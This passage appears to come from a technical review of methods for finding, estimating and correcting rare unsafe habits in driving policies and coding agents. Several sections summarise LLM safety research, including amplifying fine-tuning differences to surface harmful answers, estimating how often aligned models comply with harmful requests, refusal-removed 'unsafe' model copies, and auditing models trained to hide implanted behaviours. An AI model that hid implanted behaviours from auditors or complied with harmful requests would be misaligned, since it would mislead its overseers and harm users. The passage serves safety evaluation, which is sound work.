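Suppose a hidden cyclist rides out in one of every 10,000 approaches to a junction, and the testers make this happen in half of their runs. To correct for the difference, they weight each run with a cyclist by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 200 runs, 100 include a cyclist, and the car hits 20 of them. The estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.0002/200, or one crash in 50,000 approaches, with a standard error of about 21% of that estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 1.1 million runs to be equally precise.

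Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed only if the testers have picked the right danger. The 100 runs without a cyclist each have a weight of about 2. If the car hit a pedestrian in one of them, that crash would add one percentage point to the estimated rate, 500 times as much as all 20 collisions with cyclists. The estimates are right on average over many repetitions of the test, but when the testers have overlooked a danger, a single test will usually underestimate the rate and occasionally overestimate it by a wide margin.

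The test must also give every situation that can occur in ordinary use some chance of appearing, because a situation that never appears in the test adds nothing to the estimate. The four-legged robot's test therefore included some situations from ordinary use.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) applies importance sampling to the vehicles around the tested car. At each moment, a program takes each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make and multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that a crash would follow. It then makes the manoeuvres with a high product more common in the test. A sudden cut-in, for instance, might be unusual but quite likely to cause a crash. Weighting the results to correct for the changed frequencies gives an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

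The program has to estimate the chance of a crash without data on how the tested car will respond, so it uses a model of human driving as a stand-in. This seems reasonable for a policy that copies people, but if the stand-in always stops fully at stop signs, the program will treat a cyclist crossing in front of the car as harmless and won't make such crossings more frequent in the test. If the real policy rolls through stop signs, the test would then need about as many runs as ordinary testing to reveal it.

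In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Most moments in a drive are uneventful and contain little information about crashes, so the researchers trained only on the critical moments and called the method dense reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used the same technique to generate tests.

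### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Researchers first used it on a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applies it to cars. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

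$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the simulator's next action, such as making a pedestrian speed up, and $E$ is the set of states that count as failures. A search program controls the simulator and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. A pedestrian is more likely to walk slightly faster than average than to sprint into the road, so if both lead to a collision, the program chooses the faster walk.

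This kind of search is useful for latent hazards because testers don't have to name the trigger. If the car rolls through junctions and the simulator contains cyclists, the search may find that a cyclist arriving at the wrong moment is an easy way to cause a collision.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided and to return the same kinds of failure repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, they found a wider range of failures. Testers could also replay each crash with a car that stops fully at the sign. If that car crashes too, the crash is poor evidence of an unsafe practice, because no feasible alternative would have prevented it.

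The most likely failure can also be a misleading guide to the total risk. Suppose the most probable path to a crash has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and 10,000 other paths each have a one-in-ten-million chance. The total probability of a crash is then about one in 1,000, roughly 1,000 times that of the first path alone. A stress test is therefore better for finding failures than for deciding whether a car is safe enough to sell.

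### When the simulated world is wrong

All of these driving tests depend on how well the simulator represents real traffic. In the formula for importance sampling, $p$ is the simulator's probability, so an error in $p$ causes an error in the estimate. If hidden cyclists are ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, the estimated rate of collisions with them will be ten times too low, however many runs the testers do. If the simulator contains no hidden cyclists, the estimated rate will be zero.

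*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes behavioural, kinematic and distributional biases in existing simulations of dangerous traffic. These biases mean that simulated road users may react unlike people, move in ways that real vehicles can't, or meet in combinations that seldom occur on real roads. Behavioural bias could hide the danger of a rolling stop if simulated cyclists always brake in time. Kinematic bias could make a careful policy look dangerous if, for example, a simulated van jumps sideways in a way no driver could avoid.

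CrashSim, the program the paper introduces, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should help with familiar kinds of crash, but it is less likely to help with a practice that has rarely led to a recorded crash, as is often true of latent hazards.

Recorded traffic, the other main source for simulators, has its own errors. If Zhang, Chung and colleagues are right about the Waymo data, a simulator trained on that data would probably surround the tested car with traffic that is slightly too gentle.

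### Amplifying what training changed

For a language model, testers can often exaggerate the effect of the latest round of training and see what appears. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (August 2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, describes how to do this with a model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Testers run the model from before the training alongside the one from after it, and sample each token from

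$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength. Since logits are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, this is the same as

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

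Suppose training raised the probability of a token from 0.1% to 1%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the amplified model raises it further, to about 2%, because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2. The effect compounds over a longer answer, so if ten tokens in a row each become twice as likely, the sequence becomes about 1,000 times as likely.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They asked each version an unrelated question from a user who was fed up with her husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 runs. With amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$, it did so about once in 30. A tester would need around 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified runs.

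Another language model labelled which answers were harmful, and some of its labels look doubtful. One answer it labelled harmful begins "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving". The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the mixture, and a few wrong labels could not explain so large an increase.

Amplification can also give an early warning during training. The researchers followed another small model, OLMo 2 1B, through a round of reinforcement learning that made it more willing to comply with a harmful request. After 5% of the training, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary runs, while the amplified version complied in one of every 25. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied in one of every 100 runs.

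These amplified rates don't measure how often the model misbehaves in normal use. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours and notes that it would overestimate their frequency. Testers who find a careless command this way still have to measure how often the unmodified agent runs it.

The method also amplifies only what training changed. Suppose a coding model already pasted users' text into database queries before fine-tuning, and does so equally often afterwards. The logits for that habit are the same before and after, so amplification doesn't make it more frequent. If fine-tuning made the habit somewhat rarer, amplification would make it rarer still and harder to detect. The method is therefore better suited to finding habits learned from a new batch of agent traces than those learned from years of public code.

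A different reference model might help with the older habits. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two ways of comparing models on 56 language models with 14 implanted behaviours that the models had been trained not to confess. One, adversarial decoding, also amplifies differences in logits. It still worked when the researchers had no access to the original model and instead used a reference model prompted to behave safely.

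Testers could similarly compare a coding agent with a copy told to write secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues reminded four models about security, and three of them wrote secure code more often, so there should be a difference to amplify. Nobody appears to have tested this on ordinary careless habits.

### Estimating the rate

To decide whether a fault is rare enough to accept, developers need to estimate its rate. This is difficult with language models because the same request can produce a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

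| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing one answer per request makes Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, and all but the smallest model look nearly perfect. Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes too much computation for routine use, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

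Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to three very small language models and looked at how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true values. They then tested estimation methods, limiting each to 65,536 runs.

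Importance sampling worked best. It searched for inputs that made the chosen token likely and weighted them as in the driving example. The researchers also tried methods that need no search. In one, they split the model's internal activity in each run into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them in every possible way. This turned 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

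The search can fail when suitable inputs are hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that it often finds none for the rarest outputs. The estimate then falls to zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the behaviour never occurs.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on whole answers to a fixed request. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a constant vector to its internal activity, which made refusals less likely. They kept this version close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities or by using the unsafe one only for the first part of an answer. They then sampled answers from it and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.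 For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The rate of harmful answers to one request is a poor predictor of the rate for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase requests without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful answers. They estimated that Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million times. When the question was reworded, it did so 19% of the time. A coding agent's behaviour may depend just as strongly on how a user phrases a task.

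### Extending a trend to the tested model

In 2026, Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri developed a method called Logit Path Extrapolation, which also starts from a less safe version of the tested model. They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and blended the two models' logits:

$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

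A blend of the two models is the unsafe copy at $\alpha = 0$ and the original model at $\alpha = 1$. The logarithm of the rate at which blends complied with a harmful request fell roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rose, as long as the rate was below about 50%. Extending this line to $\alpha = 1$ gives an estimate for the original model. For example, if a blend complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$, the line gives 0.1% at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.01% for the original model. The two measurements need a few hundred runs, whereas measuring the 0.01% rate directly would need tens of thousands.

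The researchers tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. They used it to distinguish requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 runs from those it would always refuse. The method matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs.

That tests ranking, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. The method also outperformed importance sampling, but the researchers sampled directly from the unsafe copy. They did not tune it to stay close to the original, which Angell and colleagues had done. There is also no general reason to expect a straight line for other models or for habits such as skipping a backup.

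### When the comparison model fails differently

A less safe model can mislead testers if it fails in different ways from the model they are testing. Suppose a coding agent destroys a user's files in ten of every million runs, twice by deleting the wrong folder and eight times by overwriting a file during a move. The testers' less safe model deletes the wrong folder in 40% of runs but overwrites a file in only one run in ten million.

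If they sample 1,000 runs from the unsafe version, about 400 show a deleted folder, each with a weight of 0.000002/0.4. The estimated rate is two in a million, which is five times too low. Repeating the test gives nearly the same answer each time, so it looks reliable. But once in about 10,000 repetitions, a run with an overwritten file appears, and its weight of 80 raises the estimate to 8%, which is 8,000 times too high. Logit Path Extrapolation would have the same weakness, because extrapolating from its blends would capture the trend in deleted folders and miss the overwritten files.

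Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that the usual check of how evenly the weights are spread can give a good result even when the sample misses whole types of failure. Their method trains a comparison model to produce the rare event more often, and penalises it for concentrating on a few ways of doing so. The penalty can't recover a type of failure that the training signal misses.

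They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate, mainly whether a given word appears in a short text. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 samples from GPT-2 Small to get within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of attempts. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including the training of the comparison model, the method used about 950 times less computing than ordinary sampling.

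The reduction in computing was much smaller for events that could happen in several ways. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method reduced computing by a factor of 11 at most, and for the more common combinations it needed more computing than ordinary sampling. Most accidents with a coding agent are probably closer to this case, since an agent can lose a user's files through many different sequences of commands.

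### Forecasting across many requests

A deployed model also receives far more requests than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample to predict how likely the model is to misbehave on the worst of these requests. They estimate the probability $p$ that the model misbehaves on each test request, then look at how the highest values of $p$ grow as the number of requests increases.

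They found that $-\ln p$ for the worst request tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a $p$ of one in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a $p$ of one in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or 0.75 times its earlier value. Applying the same factor twice more predicts a $p$ of about one in 180 for the worst of 10,000 requests and one in 49 for the worst of 100,000.

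The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method relies on future requests coming from the same source as the test requests.

A latent hazard may not follow such a smooth trend. If a driving policy passes too close on 80% of narrow streets with a parked van and almost never elsewhere, the risk jumps as soon as the sample includes one of these streets. If one request in 10,000 puts a coding agent in a similar situation, a sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the trend among the other requests would not reveal the hazard.

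Testers who can't see inside a model can still search for rare behaviour in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a small probability into a product of larger ones:

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Each event $F_j$ is a more severe version of the one before, and $F_m$ is the behaviour $F$ that the testers care about. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then an extremely long answer has a probability of one in 1,000. Testers look for each level near the prompts that reached the previous one, so they don't have to wait for a one-in-1,000 event. The researchers used this method to measure excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

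The method requires a behaviour that can be measured on a scale, such as speed at a stop line or the gap left beside a parked van. It would not suit the presence or absence of a backup. The researchers also warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use, because they generated their prompts artificially.

### Comparing two models without knowing what to look for

All methods that estimate how often a behaviour occurs require testers to specify the behaviour. Model comparison tools instead list the differences between two models and leave people to decide which ones matter. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that can compare models with different designs. It breaks the models' internal activity into thousands of features, which correspond roughly to concepts, and separates the features both models share from those only one has.

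In one comparison, the tool found a feature linked to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Qwen would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The tool found the feature in all five attempts. But a single comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which may matter for safety, and the tool doesn't show whether a feature came from the training data or from a deliberate decision. By March 2026, the researchers had not used the tool on the most capable models.

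A simpler approach may work about as well in many cases. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped similar descriptions. They compared this with a feature-based method, though not Anthropic's, that also used only the models' answers. The two were about equally accurate, and the simple method's descriptions were easier to connect with behaviour. For example, the simple method found that a new version of Gemini organised information in tables, while the feature-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens.

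Both methods detected that researchers had fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of the test answers. Both failed with a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female, because the model almost never expressed that assumption in its answers to these prompts. A careless command that an agent runs once in 10,000 sessions would probably also go undetected. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that are likely to bring out the behaviour, but testers can do that only if they already suspect a particular behaviour.

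Comparing two policies also can't reveal a habit they share. Two driving policies trained on recordings from the same fleet would probably both roll through stop signs, and a policy trained on another company's drivers might well do the same.

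## What should be done with unsafe demonstrations once they are found?

If the data contain enough safe examples of the same situation, developers can often delete the unsafe ones. Otherwise, deleting them can make the policy more dangerous, so developers have to supply a safe action by correcting the recordings or making new ones. They can also keep unsafe recordings as examples of what to avoid, but these don't show the policy what to do instead.

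### Five remedies for a rolling stop

Suppose a small dataset contains 1,000 approaches to junctions. At 100 of them there was a stop sign, and every driver rolled across the line at about 5 mph. At the other 900 the driver had right of way and crossed at about 30 mph. An auditor flags the 100 rolls and the developer deletes them. A policy trained on the remaining data has no example of a stop sign, and the most similar situations it has seen are the 900 crossings at 30 mph. It may well cross at that speed at a stop sign too, which is worse than rolling. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related limit in *RedLight-VLA*. Their method gives rare driving more weight but cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the logs.

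The developer could instead cut only the seconds in which each car crosses the line. This keeps the rest of the drive, including the slowing down, but the policy still has no guidance on what to do at the line. Cutting is also awkward for coding agents, which see their own earlier actions. If a developer leaves a careless deletion in a trace but excludes it from the training loss, the agent learns the steps after the deletion but doesn't learn to make a backup before it.

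Replacing the action means changing the recorded speed at the line from 5 mph to zero, but then the rest of the recording no longer matches. None of the drives shows a stationary car at a stop line, so the policy may stop there and fail to start moving again. Sudhakar and colleagues report that driving policies already have this problem, because drivers start from rest in only about 2.8% of recorded frames.

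To keep the rolling stops as negative examples, the developer needs a training method that can use them. Reversing the sign of the cloning loss doesn't work, because the policy can then lower its total loss without limit by pushing the probability of one bad action toward zero. The penalty has to level off as that probability falls. Even then, the policy can avoid crossing at 5 mph by crossing at 10 mph instead of stopping.

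New recordings of full stops show the whole manoeuvre, including setting off, and Tesla may have used them in its special stop-sign training. If the 100 rolling stops stay in the data, a policy that samples its actions needs 9,900 full stops to reduce its rate of rolling stops to 1%. A policy that always takes the most likely action needs only 101. The new drives should also resemble the old ones in other respects, or the policy may learn to stop only when the camera is positioned as it was in the test cars.

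| Remedy | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the recording | Safe examples of the same situation | Leaves no guidance if there are none, and loses the good parts of the recording |
| Cut out the unsafe segment | The start and end of the unsafe act | Leaves a gap at the critical moment |
| Replace the action | Knowledge of the safe action | The rest of the recording no longer follows from it |
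| Keep it as a negative example | A label and a suitable training method | The policy may find another unsafe action |
| Add safe examples | New recordings of the same situation | The habit persists if the new examples are too few |

### A few labelled recordings and many unlabelled ones

Auditors rarely have time to label every recording. Burnwal and colleagues designed SafeMIL for developers who have a few recordings that they know are unsafe and many that nobody has checked. Their tests used 50 known unsafe recordings and 200 unchecked ones.

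An unchecked recording may be as unsafe as a labelled one, so comparing them one against one would be unreliable. SafeMIL compares bags, which are groups of $K$ recordings drawn at random. One bag comes from the labelled recordings and the other from the unchecked ones. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unchecked recordings are safe, the chance that their bag contains at least one safe recording is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

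If only 5% of demonstrations are safe, the chance that a randomly drawn bag contains at least one safe demonstration is 34% for a bag of eight and 99.9% for a bag of 128, the size the researchers used.

A neural network then learns a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The score of a bag $B$ is the average total cost of its recordings:

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

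Here $\tau$ is a recording, $t$ is a time step, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so later steps count slightly less. Training adjusts the network to give the labelled bag $B_n$ a higher score than the unchecked bag $B_u$, by minimising

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}}{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}+e^{\text{Score}(B_u)}}$$

Over many pairs of bags, the network learns to assign high costs to whatever is more common in the unsafe recordings, without anyone having to mark the moment when something went wrong. The researchers filled the bags with excerpts of five or ten steps to save computation. Some excerpts from unsafe recordings are harmless, but the average cost in a large bag of them should still be higher than in a bag of safe excerpts.

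Finally, SafeMIL trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the unchecked recordings, giving each one the weight

$$w(\tau) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the tests, a recording with a total cost of 2.5 gets about 1/55 the weight of one with a cost of 0.5. This is a soft form of deletion, so it also depends on the unchecked data containing safe examples. On two tasks, the researchers got similar results when they weighted individual steps instead of whole recordings, which is closer to cutting out a segment.

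The SafeMIL experiments covered six simulated tasks. In three, a robot had to move as fast as possible within a speed limit. In the other three, it had to navigate without touching hazards or crossing boundaries. On the scale in the table, a cost of 0 and a reward of 1 match a reference policy that had access to the true costs and rewards.

| Task | Cost, ordinary cloning | Lowest cost, four comparison methods | Cost, SafeMIL | Reward, ordinary cloning | Reward, SafeMIL |
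|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four tasks, but it was no safer than ordinary cloning on the button task. Burnwal and colleagues say it doesn't degrade the reward, but this is slightly overstated, since the reward fell by 5% to 14% on four tasks.

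The labelled recordings were also obviously unsafe. Their average cost ranged from 88 to 325 across tasks, compared with 10 to 16 for safe recordings. A two-second roll in a twenty-minute drive would stand out much less. If an auditor had found most of the rolls in one suburb, the network might learn to treat driving in that suburb as unsafe. Labelling short clips from many junctions would reduce both problems.

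SafeMIL's mathematics assumes that unsafe recordings are about equally unsafe. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, a paper for the AAMAS conference, allow the unchecked recordings to be unsafe to varying degrees. OSIL also learns a cost by comparing labelled and unchecked recordings, but it then trains a second network, $Q_c$, to estimate the total future cost of an action. The policy minimises

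$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\right]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second penalises the policy's expected cost from the starting situation $s_0$. The penalty's weight, $\alpha$, rises when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones. SafeMIL can only favour some recordings over others, whereas OSIL can push the policy away from an action that most of the recordings contain. OSIL then relies on $Q_c$ to estimate the cost of actions that nobody demonstrated.

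OSIL's average cost over the same six tasks was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best comparison method. On the circle task, its performance declined gradually as the researchers cut the number of labelled recordings from 50 to five, but it stayed ahead of the other methods. The researchers did not compare OSIL with SafeMIL, and the two papers measure cost on different scales, so it's unclear which is safer.

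### Guessing what the teacher meant

A developer without any labels can try to correct the recorded actions automatically. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that all the demonstrators were trying to teach the same behaviour and made mistakes while doing so. They write the training loss in a general form:

$$L = -\sum_{(s,a)}\ \sum_{a'\in C(s,a)} R(s,a')\,\log\pi(a'\mid s)$$

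$C(s,a)$ is the set of actions the person might have meant when they took action $a$, and $R$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the policy should copy each of them. In ordinary cloning, $C$ contains only the recorded action and $R$ is 1. Deleting a demonstration sets its $R$ to 0.

In the researchers' method, Counter-BC, $C$ contains every action within a distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one. $R$ is the policy's own probability for each action, rescaled to sum to 1 over $C$. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses a single action close to each recorded one, so training favours a simple pattern that nearly fits all the demonstrations.

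Twenty people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, and they sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. The robot played better with Counter-BC than with ordinary cloning or two other methods. In simulations, though, setting $\Delta$ too high could make Counter-BC worse than ordinary cloning.

Counter-BC works for clumsy demonstrations, but it could make a shared unsafe habit worse. If nearly every driver rolls through a stop sign, the simplest explanation is that everyone meant to roll through, and the full stops look like mistakes. Sagheb and Losey recommend the method only when the teachers share an intent.

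### Correcting late takeovers

Drivers who supervise a self-driving car supply a replacement action whenever they take over. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. A model trained to copy these recordings directly can learn the wrong behavior, because some drivers react late and others take over when the car's plan is fine.

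For each moment, the researchers assembled alternative paths by moving the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by adding the car's own 32 plans, with three random variations of each. They then trained a scoring network to give higher scores to paths close to good recorded driving, and a lower score to the recorded path if a takeover followed within six seconds. They replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if an alternative scored clearly higher. They then retrained the part of the model that plans the car's path.

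They tested the result on 587 difficult scenes they had reconstructed from other takeovers. A run succeeded if the car produced a valid path and hit nothing.

| Scene | Original policy | Trained on the takeovers as recorded | Trained on the corrected takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
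| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct copying helped overall but lowered the success rate in two of the five kinds of scene. In a separate comparison, replacing more of the recorded paths did not help. The success rate was 81.39% with about 34% of the targets replaced, and 79.36% with 78% replaced under looser rules.

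The surrounding traffic in these tests followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so the rates may not carry over to real roads. The method also depends on the supervising driver noticing a problem, and a driver who rolls through stop signs in her own car is unlikely to take over when the system does the same.

### Negative examples and extra weight in driving

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, trained a policy on negative examples that they constructed themselves. They searched the GTRS policy's set of about 16,000 paths for ones that ran 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's path on average but scored zero on the NAVSIM v2 benchmark, for instance because they led to a collision. If $a$ is the distance from such a path to the human's and $d$ is its distance from the policy's path, the penalty is

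$$\max(0,\ 0.9a - d)$$

If a bad path is 0.8 metres from the human's path, the policy is penalised only when its own path is less than 0.72 metres from the bad one. A policy that matches the human exactly therefore receives no penalty. In a second exercise, the model learned to rank the human's path above the bad ones in each scene.

Training with negative examples raised the policy's score on the hard scenes of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100. Extra training without them raised it only to 38.2, so most of the gain came from the negative examples. However, the same benchmark was used to choose the negative examples and to score the policy, which weakens this evidence. In a different simulator, the policy's overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but its score on the most difficult level fell from 12.6 to 10.8. NAVSIM v2 also has no measure for stop signs, so a rolling stop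 that broke none of its rules would never become a negative example.

Sudhakar and colleagues weighted demonstrations of rare braking and acceleration up to 15 times as heavily as ordinary driving. They also trained the model to output the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line, using labels from an existing perception system. Together, these changes reduced red-light overshoot from 7.3% to 6.8%. Overshoot means that the policy's planned path crosses the stop line although the human driver stayed behind it.

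The extra weight may have contributed nothing to this reduction. Training the model to report the light and the line also gave 6.8% without it, and the researchers did not measure overshoot with the extra weight alone. They give no margin of error, and they compared the policy's planned paths with recordings rather than letting it drive. False stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

Their weights are also based on rarity rather than safety. One rule gives extra weight whenever a driver's speed falls by more than 30%, so a driver who slows from 30 mph to 5 and rolls across the line qualifies, as does one who stops fully. The overshoot measure similarly ignores cases where the human also crossed the line.

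### Keeping only secure coding traces

For coding agents, developers can add security tests to the usual outcome filter. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built 679 programming tasks from real projects whose maintainers had fixed a vulnerability. Each task removes a feature from the project and asks an agent to write it again. A language model wrote tests that attack the agent's code, and the researchers kept a set of tests only if at least one failed on the vulnerable version of the code and passed on the fixed one.

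They checked these tests on 347 tasks that also had human-written security tests. Agents produced 2,450 working solutions to these tasks, and 1,815 of them (74%) were vulnerable, even though the instructions included a security reminder or a specific hint. A filter that used only functional tests would keep all 2,450. Adding the generated security tests leaves about 640 solutions, of which about 4% are vulnerable.

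The human-written tests caught nearly as many vulnerable solutions but wrongly rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the generated tests. Many of the human-written tests checked for a detail of the original fix, so they failed code that was secure in a different way.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on another model's traces that had passed both functional and security tests.

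| Training | Python: works | Python: works and is secure | JavaScript and TypeScript: works | JavaScript and TypeScript: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Traces chosen with human-written tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Traces chosen with generated tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

The trained agent wrote more secure solutions mainly because more of its solutions worked. Across both sets of tasks, the share of working solutions that were secure rose from 12% (about 4 of 34) to 22% (18 of 82), but with so few solutions the increase could be due to chance. The main comparison is between two sets of security tests, so it doesn't show how the agent would have done with functional tests alone. The generated tests also covered more tasks than the human-written ones, which may explain some of their advantage.

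On 164 of AuraForge's 347 tasks, none of the working solutions was secure, so deleting every insecure solution would leave those tasks with no examples. The maintainers' fixes could fill this gap, because they show a safe version of the same code. Neither kind of test checks the commands an agent ran, so a trace with secure code would still pass even if the agent had carelessly deleted something.

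### Should a car break rules as people do?

Before choosing a remedy, developers have to decide whether breaking the rule was a fault. Some want cars to drive as people do, because other road users may not expect a car to follow every rule to the letter. Bogdoll and colleagues favour this approach, as does Tesla for speed limits.

Some evidence supports this view. Many of the drivers who failed NAVSIM's lane-keeping check were probably making room for something, and Tesla's speeding cars mostly kept pace with traffic. The rise in false stops in RedLight-VLA suggests that training a policy to attend to rules can also create a risk, since a car that stops at a green light could surprise the driver behind. But none of these results shows that copying human violations prevents crashes.

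Others hold that a company can't excuse a violation by pointing out that people commit it too. US regulators took this position on stop signs. A violation that is safe for a person may not be safe for a policy that sees less and reacts less precisely. The CARLA experiments with two equally good experts support this point, although those experts were programs, not people.

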